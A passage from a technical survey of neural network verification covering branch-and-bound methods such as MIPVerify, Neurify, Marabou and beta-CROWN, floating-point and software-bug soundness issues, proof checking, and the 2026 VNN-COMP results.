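Here l and u are the bounds on z. If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z, and the first requires z ≥ 0. The encoding is therefore exact. The solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the triangle relaxation, and then fixes the variables one at a time by branch and bound. The search is complete because n binary variables have only 2ⁿ combinations of values.

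For h₁ in the example, l = −0.5 and u = 1.5. At x = 0, setting a to 0.5 lets h₁ reach 0.75, as the triangle does. But setting a to 1 forces h₁ to its correct value, 0.5, and a = 0 is impossible there because z is positive.

The encoding needs good values for l and u. Tjeng and colleagues first compute them with interval arithmetic, as AI2 does with boxes, and use slower linear programs only for ReLUs that still look unstable. They removed parts of their method one at a time and measured the effect on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1:

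| Version | Mean time per image, seconds | Mean number of subproblems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.52 | 1.9 |
| Linear programs for all bounds from the start | 7.77 | 1.9 |
| Bounds that cover all valid images, not just those near the test image | 57.96 | 650 |
| −M and M in place of l and u, where M is the larger of −l and u | 4,598 | 1,279 |

The third row excludes about an hour spent computing the bounds once for all images. The last row adds to the doubts about Gurobi's poor results in the first tests of Reluplex, because those tests encoded every ReLU with the same very large constant.

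Running time depends more on the number of unstable ReLUs than on the size of the network. Verification took an average of 3.52 seconds for a network with a mean of 121 unstable ReLUs, and 135.74 seconds for one with the same architecture but different training, which had a mean of 546. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images for the largest network tested, which had 107,496 ReLUs. The method found the smallest change that causes a given misclassification 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, although the Reluplex times came from another team's tests.

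The method slows down when interval arithmetic gives loose bounds in deep networks. RefineZono, by Singh and colleagues, combines zonotopes with exact solvers. It starts from DeepZ's tighter bounds, then refines those of selected neurons with mixed-integer programs in the early layers and linear programs in later ones, where exact solving takes too long. In a small example, the property to prove is that the first output exceeds the second. DeepZ alone gives a lower bound of 1.65 for the first and an upper bound of 3.6 for the second. These bounds are too loose to prove the property. After refinement, they are 3.25 and 3, so the first output must be larger. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, RefineZono took 14 minutes on images for which the method of Tjeng and colleagues didn't finish in several days.

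### From ReluVal to Neurify

ReluVal's developers moved from input splits to neuron splits in Neurify, because halving one of 784 pixel ranges barely tightens the bounds. They also changed how the tool treats an unstable ReLU. ReluVal often replaces its symbolic bounds with constants, but Neurify keeps them by using two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

These are the edges of DeepZ's parallelogram, so for the |x| network on [−1, 1] Neurify also gets the exact output range, [0, 1], where ReluVal gets [0, 2]. According to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, the new bounds cut the over-approximation error by a further 59.64% on average. Liu and colleagues note that the new bounds are not tighter everywhere. In this example, the lower line for ReLU(x) is 0.5x, which falls to −0.5, while ReluVal's lower bound is 0.

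If the bounds don't prove the property, Neurify ranks the unstable ReLUs by how strongly they influence the output, using the same kind of derivative bounds that ReluVal uses for inputs. It splits the top-ranked ReLU into two cases, as Reluplex would, and passes both to a linear solver. If neither case has a solution, the property holds. A solution may not be a real counterexample, because the other ReLUs are still relaxed, so Neurify runs the network on it to check. If the network's output satisfies the property, Neurify splits another ReLU. Once it has split all the unstable ReLUs, the constraints are exact, so the method is complete in exact arithmetic.

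Neurify's developers report that it was on average 5,000 times as fast as Reluplex and 20 times as fast as ReluVal. But in tests by Bunel and colleagues, it solved none of the easier MNIST properties within 100 seconds. They attribute much of the difference between such methods to the order in which the methods split ReLUs.

### Marabou and Conv-Reluplex

Marabou, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the direct successor to Reluplex. It still uses simplex search, lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily, and splits into cases when repairs fail. It adds symbolic bounds like ReluVal's, support for other piecewise linear functions, and a parallel mode that divides the problem among processor cores. Like Reluplex, it is complete because it can split every ReLU if necessary, and it is limited by the time its linear solver spends on each subproblem. Shmuel and Katz found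 that tightening Marabou's bounds before the first split can make a large difference.

*Conv-Reluplex* leaves Reluplex unchanged and applies it to part of a convolutional network. The framework runs an image through the convolutional and pooling layers, then uses Reluplex to check whether small changes to the resulting features can alter the label. If Reluplex finds such features, the framework tries to construct an image that produces them:

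1. To undo max-pooling, it lowers any value that exceeds the new maximum. If a block holds 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the new maximum is 4, the block becomes 1, 1, 4 and 4.
2. To undo a convolution and its ReLU, it solves a linear program for pixel values between 0 and 1. A positive feature must equal its weighted sum, while a feature of 0 only requires the weighted sum to be at most 0.

If the linear program has no solution, the framework discards the counterexample.

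For one image of a 6, Reluplex proved that no feature change of up to 0.2 alters the label, but found that a change of 0.3 can make it a 5. The proof covers a box of features, and the paper doesn't translate this into a permitted change to the pixels. Reluplex is complete for the fully connected layers, but the whole framework isn't complete for images. The pooling step can only lower values, so it can't reproduce a counterexample that needs a larger maximum. The linear program can also fail for one choice of values when another would have worked.

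The images it does find can still be useful for training. After the network was trained on 300 of them along with ordinary images, its accuracy on other generated images rose from 0% to 99.65%, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 0.09 percentage points.

### Split constraints in beta-CROWN

Bound propagation, as in CROWN, is much faster than solving a linear program, but on its own it uses splits poorly, because it produces a linear function of the inputs and maximises it over the whole input box, including inputs that the splits have ruled out.

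Suppose a verifier splits the example on h₂ and looks at the active case, where x ≥ 0 and h₂ = x. CROWN replaces h₁ with its upper line, 0.75(x + 1), and obtains

y ≤ 0.75(x + 1) − 2x = 0.75 − 1.25x.

On [−1, 1] the maximum is 2, at x = −1, which is outside this subproblem. Here the verifier could shrink the input range to [0, 1], but in a deep network the inputs that make a given neuron active rarely form a box.

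Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this with Lagrange multipliers. A multiplier β is a number of at least 0, with one for each split. In this subproblem x is never negative, so adding βx to an upper bound leaves it valid:

y ≤ 0.75 − 1.25x + βx.

With β = 1.25, the x terms cancel and the bound falls from 2 to 0.75. Multipliers also improve the bounds on hidden neurons. The weighted sum of h₁ is x + 0.5, and subtracting βx with β = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.5 in this subproblem. So h₁ is active and y = 0.5 − x. Setting β to 1 again then gives the exact bound on y, 0.5.

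For a whole network f, the paper writes the result as a lower bound:

min f(x) ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of [ min over x in C of (a + Pβ) · x + q · β + c ].

The minimum on the left covers only inputs that satisfy the splits, while the one on the right covers the whole input region C. Backward substitution through the layers gives a, P, q and c. If C is a box, the inner minimum has a simple formula, and the verifier improves β by gradient ascent. Every β ≥ 0 gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. If the bounds on hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with triangles. If the verifier also improves the hidden bounds, the result can be tighter.

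The method suits graphics processors (GPUs) because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a GPU can run for many subproblems at once. Linear solvers are hard to parallelise in this way.

The multipliers are also what makes the method complete. Consider the subproblem where h₁ is inactive and h₂ is active. It requires both x ≤ −0.5 and x ≥ 0, so it contains no inputs. CROWN computes y ≤ −2x, which can still reach 2 on [−1, 1], and there is nothing left to split. Branch and bound with CROWN alone would therefore never close this subproblem. With one multiplier per split, the bound becomes

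y ≤ −2x − β₁(x + 0.5) + β₂x.

If β₂ = β₁ + 2, the right-hand side is −0.5β₁, which falls without limit as β₁ grows. This proves the subproblem is empty.

Wang and colleagues tested beta-CROWN on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with a one-hour limit. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which ReLU to split.

| Bounds | Splitting rule | Mean time, seconds | Mean number of subproblems | Timeouts |
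|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| CROWN, without split constraints in the bounds | Another rule | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| beta-CROWN | BaBSR | 226 | 509,609 | 6% |
| beta-CROWN | FSB | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |

The first and third rows use the same splitting rule. beta-CROWN examined about 500 times as many subproblems as the linear solver, and was still ten times as fast. The times in the first two rows come from the papers that introduced those methods, so hardware may account for part of the difference.

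Fast splitting can also outperform the multi-neuron constraints in the previous section. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, CROWN alone proved 1% of 200 images robust, and PRIMA, which uses multi-neuron constraints, proved 44.5% in an average of 136 seconds. beta-CROWN proved 70.5% in 21 seconds, and an attack showed that no verifier could prove more than 76.5%. Splitting can exceed the single-neuron limit overall, although the limit still applies within each subproblem.

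In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that all verifiers based on branch and bound, including theirs, were limited to networks far smaller than those used for the large ImageNet photo collection. The 2026 competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but a large network with many unstable ReLUs can still require far too many splits.

### Cutting planes and clipping

A verifier can reduce the number of splits by adding inequalities, called cutting planes in optimisation, that rule out impossible combinations of values. For example, the previous section's inequality h₁ − 2h₂ ≤ 0.5 gives the exact bound on y without a split.

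alpha-beta-CROWN, the verifier built on beta-CROWN, includes two methods of this kind. GCP-CROWN brings general cutting planes into bound propagation, with a multiplier for each, much as beta-CROWN does for splits. BICCOS derives new cutting planes from subproblems that the verifier has already closed. In the example, the empty subproblem shows that h₂ can't be active when h₁ is inactive. With the binary variables from the mixed-integer encoding, that is a₂ ≤ a₁, an inequality that the verifier can use in every other subproblem. Cutting planes don't affect completeness, which still comes from the splits.

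Every extra inequality makes each subproblem slower to solve. The results that Wang and colleagues collected include two earlier GPU verifiers that use the BaBSR rule. The one with bounds no tighter than the triangle relaxation needed an average of 195,480 subproblems and 808 seconds, while the one with tighter constraints needed 12,005 subproblems and 382 seconds. beta-CROWN, with the same rule and no extra constraints, took 226 seconds despite solving many more subproblems. Tighter constraints can therefore reduce total time, but only if the verifier can still process subproblems quickly.

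Clip-and-Verify, which the alpha-beta-CROWN team added in 2025, removes parts of a subproblem that can't contain a counterexample. In the example, bound propagation with 0 as the lower line for h₂ gives y ≤ 0.75x + 0.75. A counterexample must have y > 0.6, so it must also have x > −0.2. The verifier can therefore cut the input range to [−0.2, 1], where h₁ is always active. The upper bound on y then falls to 0.5, which rules out a counterexample without a split. Reluplex also derives bounds backwards from the output, but only through its simplex equations.

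According to the team's description in Kaulen and colleagues, the technique works with both input splits and neuron splits. It reduced the problem size and the total running time by more than 50% on neural Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a controlled system is stable.

### Star sets

nnenum and NNV, verifiers from Stony Brook and Vanderbilt universities, develop AI2's approach of pushing a shape through the network. They use star sets. Like a zonotope, a star set consists of a centre plus multiples of fixed vectors, but the multipliers can satisfy any list of linear inequalities instead of just lying between −1 and 1.

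Star sets avoid the precision that AI2 loses when it cuts a zonotope. In the four-point example from the section on AI2, the zonotope left after the cut still contains the impossible output (−1, 2). A star set adds the condition for the active case, 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ ≥ 0, to its list of conditions, which excludes that point and proves the property y₁ ≥ 0.

If the verifier keeps a separate star for each case of every unstable ReLU, it computes the exact set of outputs, so the method is complete. It can also find the full set of inputs that violate a property, not just one counterexample. But the number of stars can double at each unstable ReLU, and finding a neuron's exact range within a star requires solving linear programs.

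Both tools therefore start with shapes that need less computation. NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of samples to look for counterexamples. It then tries an over-approximation, then a more precise one that uses zonotopes to avoid some of the linear programs, and runs the exact analysis only if these fail. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV also has a mode that scales to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. n2v, a successor to NNV written in Python, entered the competition in 2026 and solves its linear programs in batches.

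### Learning from contradictions

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, returns to the SMT solver design that Reluplex grew out of, which splits the work between a SAT engine and a theory solver. The SAT engine chooses whether each ReLU is active or inactive, and the theory solver checks whether those choices can all hold at once. Reluplex relies on simplex, while NeuralSAT's theory solver combines a linear solver with over-approximations of the network, as used in AI2 and ReluVal.

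When the theory solver finds a contradiction, NeuralSAT records it as a clause, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. In the example, the contradiction between an inactive h₁ and an active h₂ becomes the clause "h₁ is active or h₂ is inactive". If the engine later makes h₂ active elsewhere in the search, the clause makes h₁ active without recalculating bounds. Reluplex uses contradictions mainly to undo several splits at once, whereas NeuralSAT can reuse a learned clause for the rest of the search. BICCOS records the same kind of constraint as a linear inequality.

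NeuralSAT is complete for ReLU networks because the engine has finitely many combinations of ReLU states to try. Clauses save the most time when a contradiction involves few ReLUs. If a contradiction depends on 50 splits, the clause rules out only that combination of 50 states, which the search may never reach again.

### When to split inputs and when to split neurons

Splitting inputs is usually simpler when the network has few of them. Each piece is still a box, so no piece is empty, and a smaller box tightens the bounds in every layer. Splitting on a neuron may leave the bounds in earlier layers unchanged unless the verifier works backwards from the split.

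Splitting on neurons generally works better than splitting on inputs when the network has many inputs. Choosing which input to split also becomes slow if the verifier estimates the benefit of splitting each one. Neuron splits are also safer for properties that hold with no margin, because repeatedly halving the input ranges may never finish.

The number of inputs doesn't always determine which kind of split works better. Bunel and colleagues built small networks with 5 to 25 inputs whose neurons were strongly correlated within each layer. On these networks, both of their input-splitting methods did worse than the methods that split on ReLUs.

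A verifier that splits neurons also has to choose which of hundreds to split. BaBSR estimates how much each unstable ReLU loosens the output bound, using a single backward pass through the network for all of them. The estimates are calculated as if fixing one ReLU left the bounds on the others unchanged. This is wrong when neurons are strongly correlated, and BaBSR did poorly on the networks built to test this. FSB takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes the bounds that each split would give, and picks the best. In the beta-CROWN tests above, this roughly halved the running time.

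Current tools often support both types of split. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks, and CORA splits both at the same time. Bright, new in 2026, can pass subproblems to a mixed-integer solver under certain conditions. Vibecheck, also new in 2026, combines zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs, adjustable ReLU slopes and branch and bound on a GPU. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

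## Can a verifier's answer be wrong?

The soundness proofs in the earlier sections are about mathematical procedures. A program that carries out such a procedure can still give a wrong answer about a network in use, for any of these reasons:

- The verifier rounds its calculations, and the rounding errors change the verdict.
- The verifier analyses the network as a function on real numbers, but the computer that runs the network also rounds, so it computes a slightly different function.
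- The verifier's code contains a mistake.

Running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes a wrong "violated", but no such simple test exists for a wrong "holds".

### Rounding in the verifier

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In double precision, which uses 64 bits per number, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 lies between them, and the computer normally rounds it to 2⁵³. The order of addition can therefore change a sum, as in this example from Szász and colleagues:

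- (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0
- (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In single precision (32 bits), the same thing happens at 2²⁴.

Reluplex used double-precision arithmetic. A run on a large network can take millions of pivots, and each one can add a rounding error. After every 5,000 pivots, the program took the current values of the non-basic variables, recalculated the basic ones from the original equations, and added up the differences from the stored values. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt the tableau from the original equations. Rebuilding took far fewer pivots than the search had, so it introduced less error. Most experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues state that the technique increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. Rebuilding restores the tableau's coefficients, but not the bounds already derived from them.

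Wang and colleagues report in the ReluVal paper that some of Reluplex's counterexamples were false because of rounding. ReluVal uses 32-bit numbers and rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose a neuron's output lies in [0.00000001, 0.00000002] and the computer keeps only seven decimal places. Ordinary rounding gives [0, 0], which is still [0, 0] after multiplication by a weight of 1,000, although the correct interval is [0.00001, 0.00002]. Outward rounding gives [0, 0.0000001] and then [0, 0.0001], which is too wide but contains the correct interval. Because outward rounding widens the intervals, a property with an extremely small margin may stay undecided however often ReluVal splits the input.

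AI2's soundness condition is stated for real-valued vectors, so it holds on a computer only if the code that calculates the shapes also allows for rounding. DeepZ widens its intervals to do this, and PyRAT also accounts for floating-point error.

Verifiers that rely on a general-purpose solver inherit the solver's rounding errors. Zombori and colleagues showed in 2021 that someone who supplies a network can exploit these errors by building the network so that a mixed-integer solver gives a wrong answer. Szász and colleagues ran this attack on several verifiers. It produced wrong answers from MIPVerify (the tool by Tjeng and colleagues), MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use optimisation, but not from the tools that rely on bound propagation, such as DeepZ and beta-CROWN.

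### The network as executed

Exact arithmetic would remove the verifier's own rounding errors, but its verdict could still be wrong for the network as executed. Suppose a network adds 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1, and the verifier adds them in that order with outward rounding. It obtains the interval [1, 1], which is correct in real arithmetic. If the deployed network adds 1 before subtracting 2⁵³, it returns 0, which is outside the interval.

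A verifier that uses the network's actual order avoids this error. It bounds 2⁵³ + 1 by [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and the final result by [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are correct for the executed network if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rule. They also proved that this guarantee does not hold when the order is unknown or varies between runs.

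The order in which a computer adds numbers often varies. It can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size, which is the number of inputs handled at once. A verifier could try to find the order that gives the most extreme result, but Szász and colleagues suspect that this is NP-hard, and they showed that simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find it.

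To test how much the computing environment matters, researchers modified an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on where it ran. A modified network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one environment and only 0.11% in another. For one network running on a GPU with the library PyTorch, increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 was enough to switch between the two behaviours.

They then ran eight verifiers on 100 images per network. A verifier "caught" the problem if it declared none of the images robust, and "missed" it otherwise.

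| Verifier | Network sensitive to precision | Three networks sensitive to order |
|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | missed | missed 2 |
| MN-BaB | missed | missed 2 |
| beta-CROWN, in three configurations | missed | missed 2 |
| GCP-CROWN | missed | missed 2 |
| DeepPoly | missed | missed 1 |
| RefinePoly | missed | missed 1 |
| DeepZ | missed | missed 1 |
| RefineZono | missed | missed 1 |

DeepZ and DeepPoly are in the table even though their developers designed them to be sound under floating-point arithmetic, because their bounds cover the network's real-number output and not necessarily the floating-point output of the deployed network. In 2021, Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed network. The newer attacks also work when the precision is the same.

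The order-sensitive network that every verifier missed behaved normally in all eight environments where Szász and colleagues ran it. It misbehaves only when numbers are added in an order that is possible but rare. All of these networks were built as deliberate attacks. The tests show that a proof gives little protection against a dishonest supplier who knows where the network will run, but they don't measure how often a verdict is wrong for an ordinary trained network. If a property holds with a margin larger than the total rounding error, it also holds for the executed network, but a verifier needs a reliable bound on that error to confirm this.

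Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound.

### Programming errors

A verifier with careful rounding can still have bugs. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that all the properties in one set held for vision transformers (image networks built from attention layers). No other tool found a counterexample, so the organisers had no evidence against these results. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

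Comparing tools with each other can miss a wrong "holds" on a hard problem if nobody finds a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built problems with known counterexamples that are hard to find. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept a planted counterexample only if two strong attacks failed to find any counterexample in its region, which left 206 planted counterexamples. These are hard to find because they lie very close to the boundary between two labels. On one network where each input could change by up to 0.5, a change of about 0.00026 was on average enough to restore the correct label.

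Any claim that one of these 206 properties holds is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per property and found false proofs from three of them:

| Verifier | Networks affected | False proofs on those networks |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting neurons | two with average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, splitting inputs | the same two | 7 of 10 |
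| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | the same two | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | the same two | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | two vision transformers and one network with tanh activations | 29 of 30 |

alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each block of values with its mean. The library assumed that the blocks lie side by side without overlapping, and it silently gave wrong bounds when they didn't. Agreement between the two tools would have looked like independent confirmation. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

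None of the verifiers gave a false proof on the fully connected ReLU networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without average pooling. The tools mostly ran out of time, though, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. PyRAT, the fourth verifier, gave no false proofs but also found no counterexamples on the 186 instances it supported.

Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into verifiers to see whether the benchmark would reveal them. In one test, they made alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT shrink the input region and the bounds on hidden neurons. No false proof appeared until the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and tool. The planted inputs lie within 2% of the edge of the region, so a much smaller reduction already excludes them. The verifiers probably couldn't finish a proof in time until the shrinking had made the problem much easier. In another test, the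 tools skipped randomly chosen subproblems, and no false proof appeared until they skipped at least 38%. The benchmark could therefore miss a subtler bug.

The competition adopted SoundnessBench in 2025. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance that year had a counterexample, so any UNSAT answer was suspect. The 2026 version evidently also includes properties that hold, since five tools proved 14 of its 60 instances without a penalty for those answers:

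| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The last column counts false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it doesn't by itself show that a tool is unsound. alpha-beta-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, so many of these inputs are no longer well hidden. Across the competition's whole regular track, Ladner and colleagues list one penalised answer for alpha-beta-CROWN, one for CORA, 94 for NeuralSAT, and none for PyRAT, Vibecheck, NNV, n2v or Bright.

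Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, has known answers because it encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Half of its 100 formulas are satisfiable. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple had 14 penalised answers. These problems are sensitive to rounding because only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 can be counterexamples.

### Checking a counterexample

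Even checking a counterexample by running the network on it involves rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the question. A property can hold on the original region and fail on a slightly larger one, so a tool that proved it and a tool that "refuted" it could both count as correct.

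In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input in a fixed environment and checked the output. If the output also satisfied the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct and overruled any rival tool's answer of "holds". If the output missed by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but its answer didn't count against a rival.

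The network for |x| on [−1, 1], whose largest output is 1, shows the difference:

| Property | Submitted input | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is below 0.999 | 1 | 1 | Correct, and a rival's "holds" is wrong |
| y is below 1.00005 | 1 | 1 | Full points, but no effect on a rival |
| y is below 1.00005 | 1.00005 | 1.00005 | Incorrect, because the input is outside the region |

The property in the second row is true, so a tool that reports a violation there is wrong, but it gets the same points as a tool that proves the property. The organisers accepted this to avoid penalising a tool whose calculation of the output differs slightly from theirs.

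An exact counterexample under this rule shows how the network behaves when run in the organisers' environment, whereas most verifiers prove properties of the real-number function. Very close to the limit, a proof can be correct for the real-number function even though a counterexample is correct for the network as run. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such borderline cases may change with the details of execution. The fixed environment makes the decision reproducible, but the decision still depends on the software.

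### Checking a proof

A verifier can also support an answer of "holds" with a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Katz and colleagues named this as a future goal in the Reluplex paper, and Marabou has been able to produce such proofs since 2022. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how these proofs work and how to make them smaller.

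The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends in a leaf where the linear constraints contradict each other. To show the contradiction, the proof gives a multiplier for each equation. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers and adds them up, which gives an equation of the form

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ = 0.

It then computes the largest value the left side can take within the variables' bounds. If this value is negative, the equation can't hold, so the leaf contains no counterexample. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, and the solver can construct them as it runs.

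Take the |x| network again and ask whether y can reach 1.2. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, the equations include x − z₁ = 0, h₁ − z₁ = 0 and h₁ + h₂ − y = 0. With multipliers 1, −1 and 1, they add up to

x + h₂ − y = 0.

Here x is at most 1, h₂ is at most 0 and y is at least 1.2, so the left side is at most −0.2, a contradiction.

The bound h₂ ≤ 0 follows from z₂ ≤ 0 through a ReLU, not from the linear equations alone, so the proof justifies it in a separate lemma. The lemma contains multipliers that prove the bound on z₂ and a rule that transfers it to h₂. The checker must confirm every lemma and every leaf, and check that each split covers both states of a ReLU. It needs no record of how the verifier chose its splits or found its bounds.

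Such a proof protects against bugs and rounding errors in the search if the checker is reliable. It doesn't cover mistakes in translating the network into equations. It also applies to the network as a function over real numbers, so it wouldn't catch the attacks by Szász and colleagues.

The main drawback is proof size, because Marabou stores every lemma it derives, including those that the final proof doesn't use. Isac and colleagues start with the bounds used in each leaf's contradiction, trace back through all the lemmas those bounds depend on, and delete the rest.

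They can delete even more lemmas when a contradiction's total is far enough below zero. In the example, replacing h₂ ≤ 0 with the original bound h₂ ≤ 1 would raise the total from −0.2 to 0.8, so the lemma is necessary. If the question were whether y can reach 2.5, the total would rise from −1.5 to −0.5, which is still negative, so they could delete the lemma. For each contradiction, the algorithm removes the lemmas with the smallest effect first and continues as long as the total stays negative.

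The table gives averages before and after this reduction, for queries that every version of the method solved. Size is the number of lists of multipliers in the proof.

| Benchmark | Size before | Size after | Checking before, seconds | Checking after, seconds | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 | 8 | +11% |
| CORA (MNIST) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 | 266 | +24% |
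| SafeNLP (text classifiers) | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +2% |
| MaxLeaky (max-pooling and leaky ReLUs) | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −2% |

On the CORA networks, checking a proof originally took longer than the average verification run of 1,278 seconds. A variant that also accounts for dependencies between lemmas across the whole proof gave similar reductions on most benchmarks and added only 10% to the verification time on CORA.

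Memory was a more serious obstacle than time. On 180 ACAS Xu queries, the original proof-producing Marabou ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 and proved 82. When it deleted unused lemmas but skipped the second reduction, it never ran out of memory and proved 107, although 29 queries reached the five-hour limit. On one query, some runs finished but the checker rejected part of the proof, and others ran out of memory. Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on this query, a kind of problem that an UNSAT answer without a proof would have hidden.

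Producing proofs is still practical only for fairly small networks. Isac and colleagues tested all the competition benchmarks that this version of Marabou could reasonably handle, whose largest networks had about 1,750 ReLUs. The competition doesn't yet require proofs for UNSAT answers, but Ladner and colleagues list requiring them as a longer-term goal.

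## How do verifiers compare in competition today?

In 2017 and 2018, each team picked its own test problems and ran its rivals' tools on its own machines. The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, replaced this with shared problems and a neutral party to run the tools. It is the best available comparison of current verifiers, although its scores should be read with some care.

### Rules and scoring

The competition groups related instances into benchmarks, such as one image classifier with 100 test images. The time limits for a benchmark's instances normally add up to at most six hours. In 2026 a benchmark's average limit per instance ranged from 20 seconds to an hour. Each team chooses one of three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two each have a GPU but fewer processors.

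A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". Since 2025, tools have received no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by those of the best tool and multiply by 100, counting a negative total as 0. The final score is the sum of these benchmark scores.

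Suppose three tools attempt a benchmark with 20 instances:

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Points | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 4 | 160 | 100 |
| B | 19 | 1 | 0 | 190 − 150 = 40 | 25 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 4 | 150 − 150 = 0 | 0 |

Tool B gave more correct answers than tool A, but its one wrong answer cancelled the points from fifteen of them. Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16.

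Every benchmark has the same weight, so an instance in a small benchmark is worth more than one in a large benchmark. Among the benchmarks that counted towards the main ranking in 2026, the smallest had 12 instances and the largest had 1,080, so an instance in the smallest was worth 90 times as much as one in the largest.

The entrants vote on which benchmarks to include. Benchmarks with votes from at least half the entrants form the regular track, and the rest go into a smaller extended track with its own ranking.

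### The 2026 ranking

The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the 13 tools:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Penalised answers | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | new |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
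| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | new |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | new |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | new |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | new |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | new |

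alpha-beta-CROWN had the best score on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, though it shared 13 of those first places with Vibecheck and often with other tools too. The two also came first and second in the extended track, ahead of PyRAT.

Penalties probably decided third place. On safeNLP, a set of 1,080 problems about text classifiers, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 penalised ones. Its total was 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points, so it scored 0 there. If it had timed out on those 86 instead, it would have scored about 89 there and finished one point ahead of PyRAT. Agate came last. Its developer says that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid, and it received a penalty for each of them.

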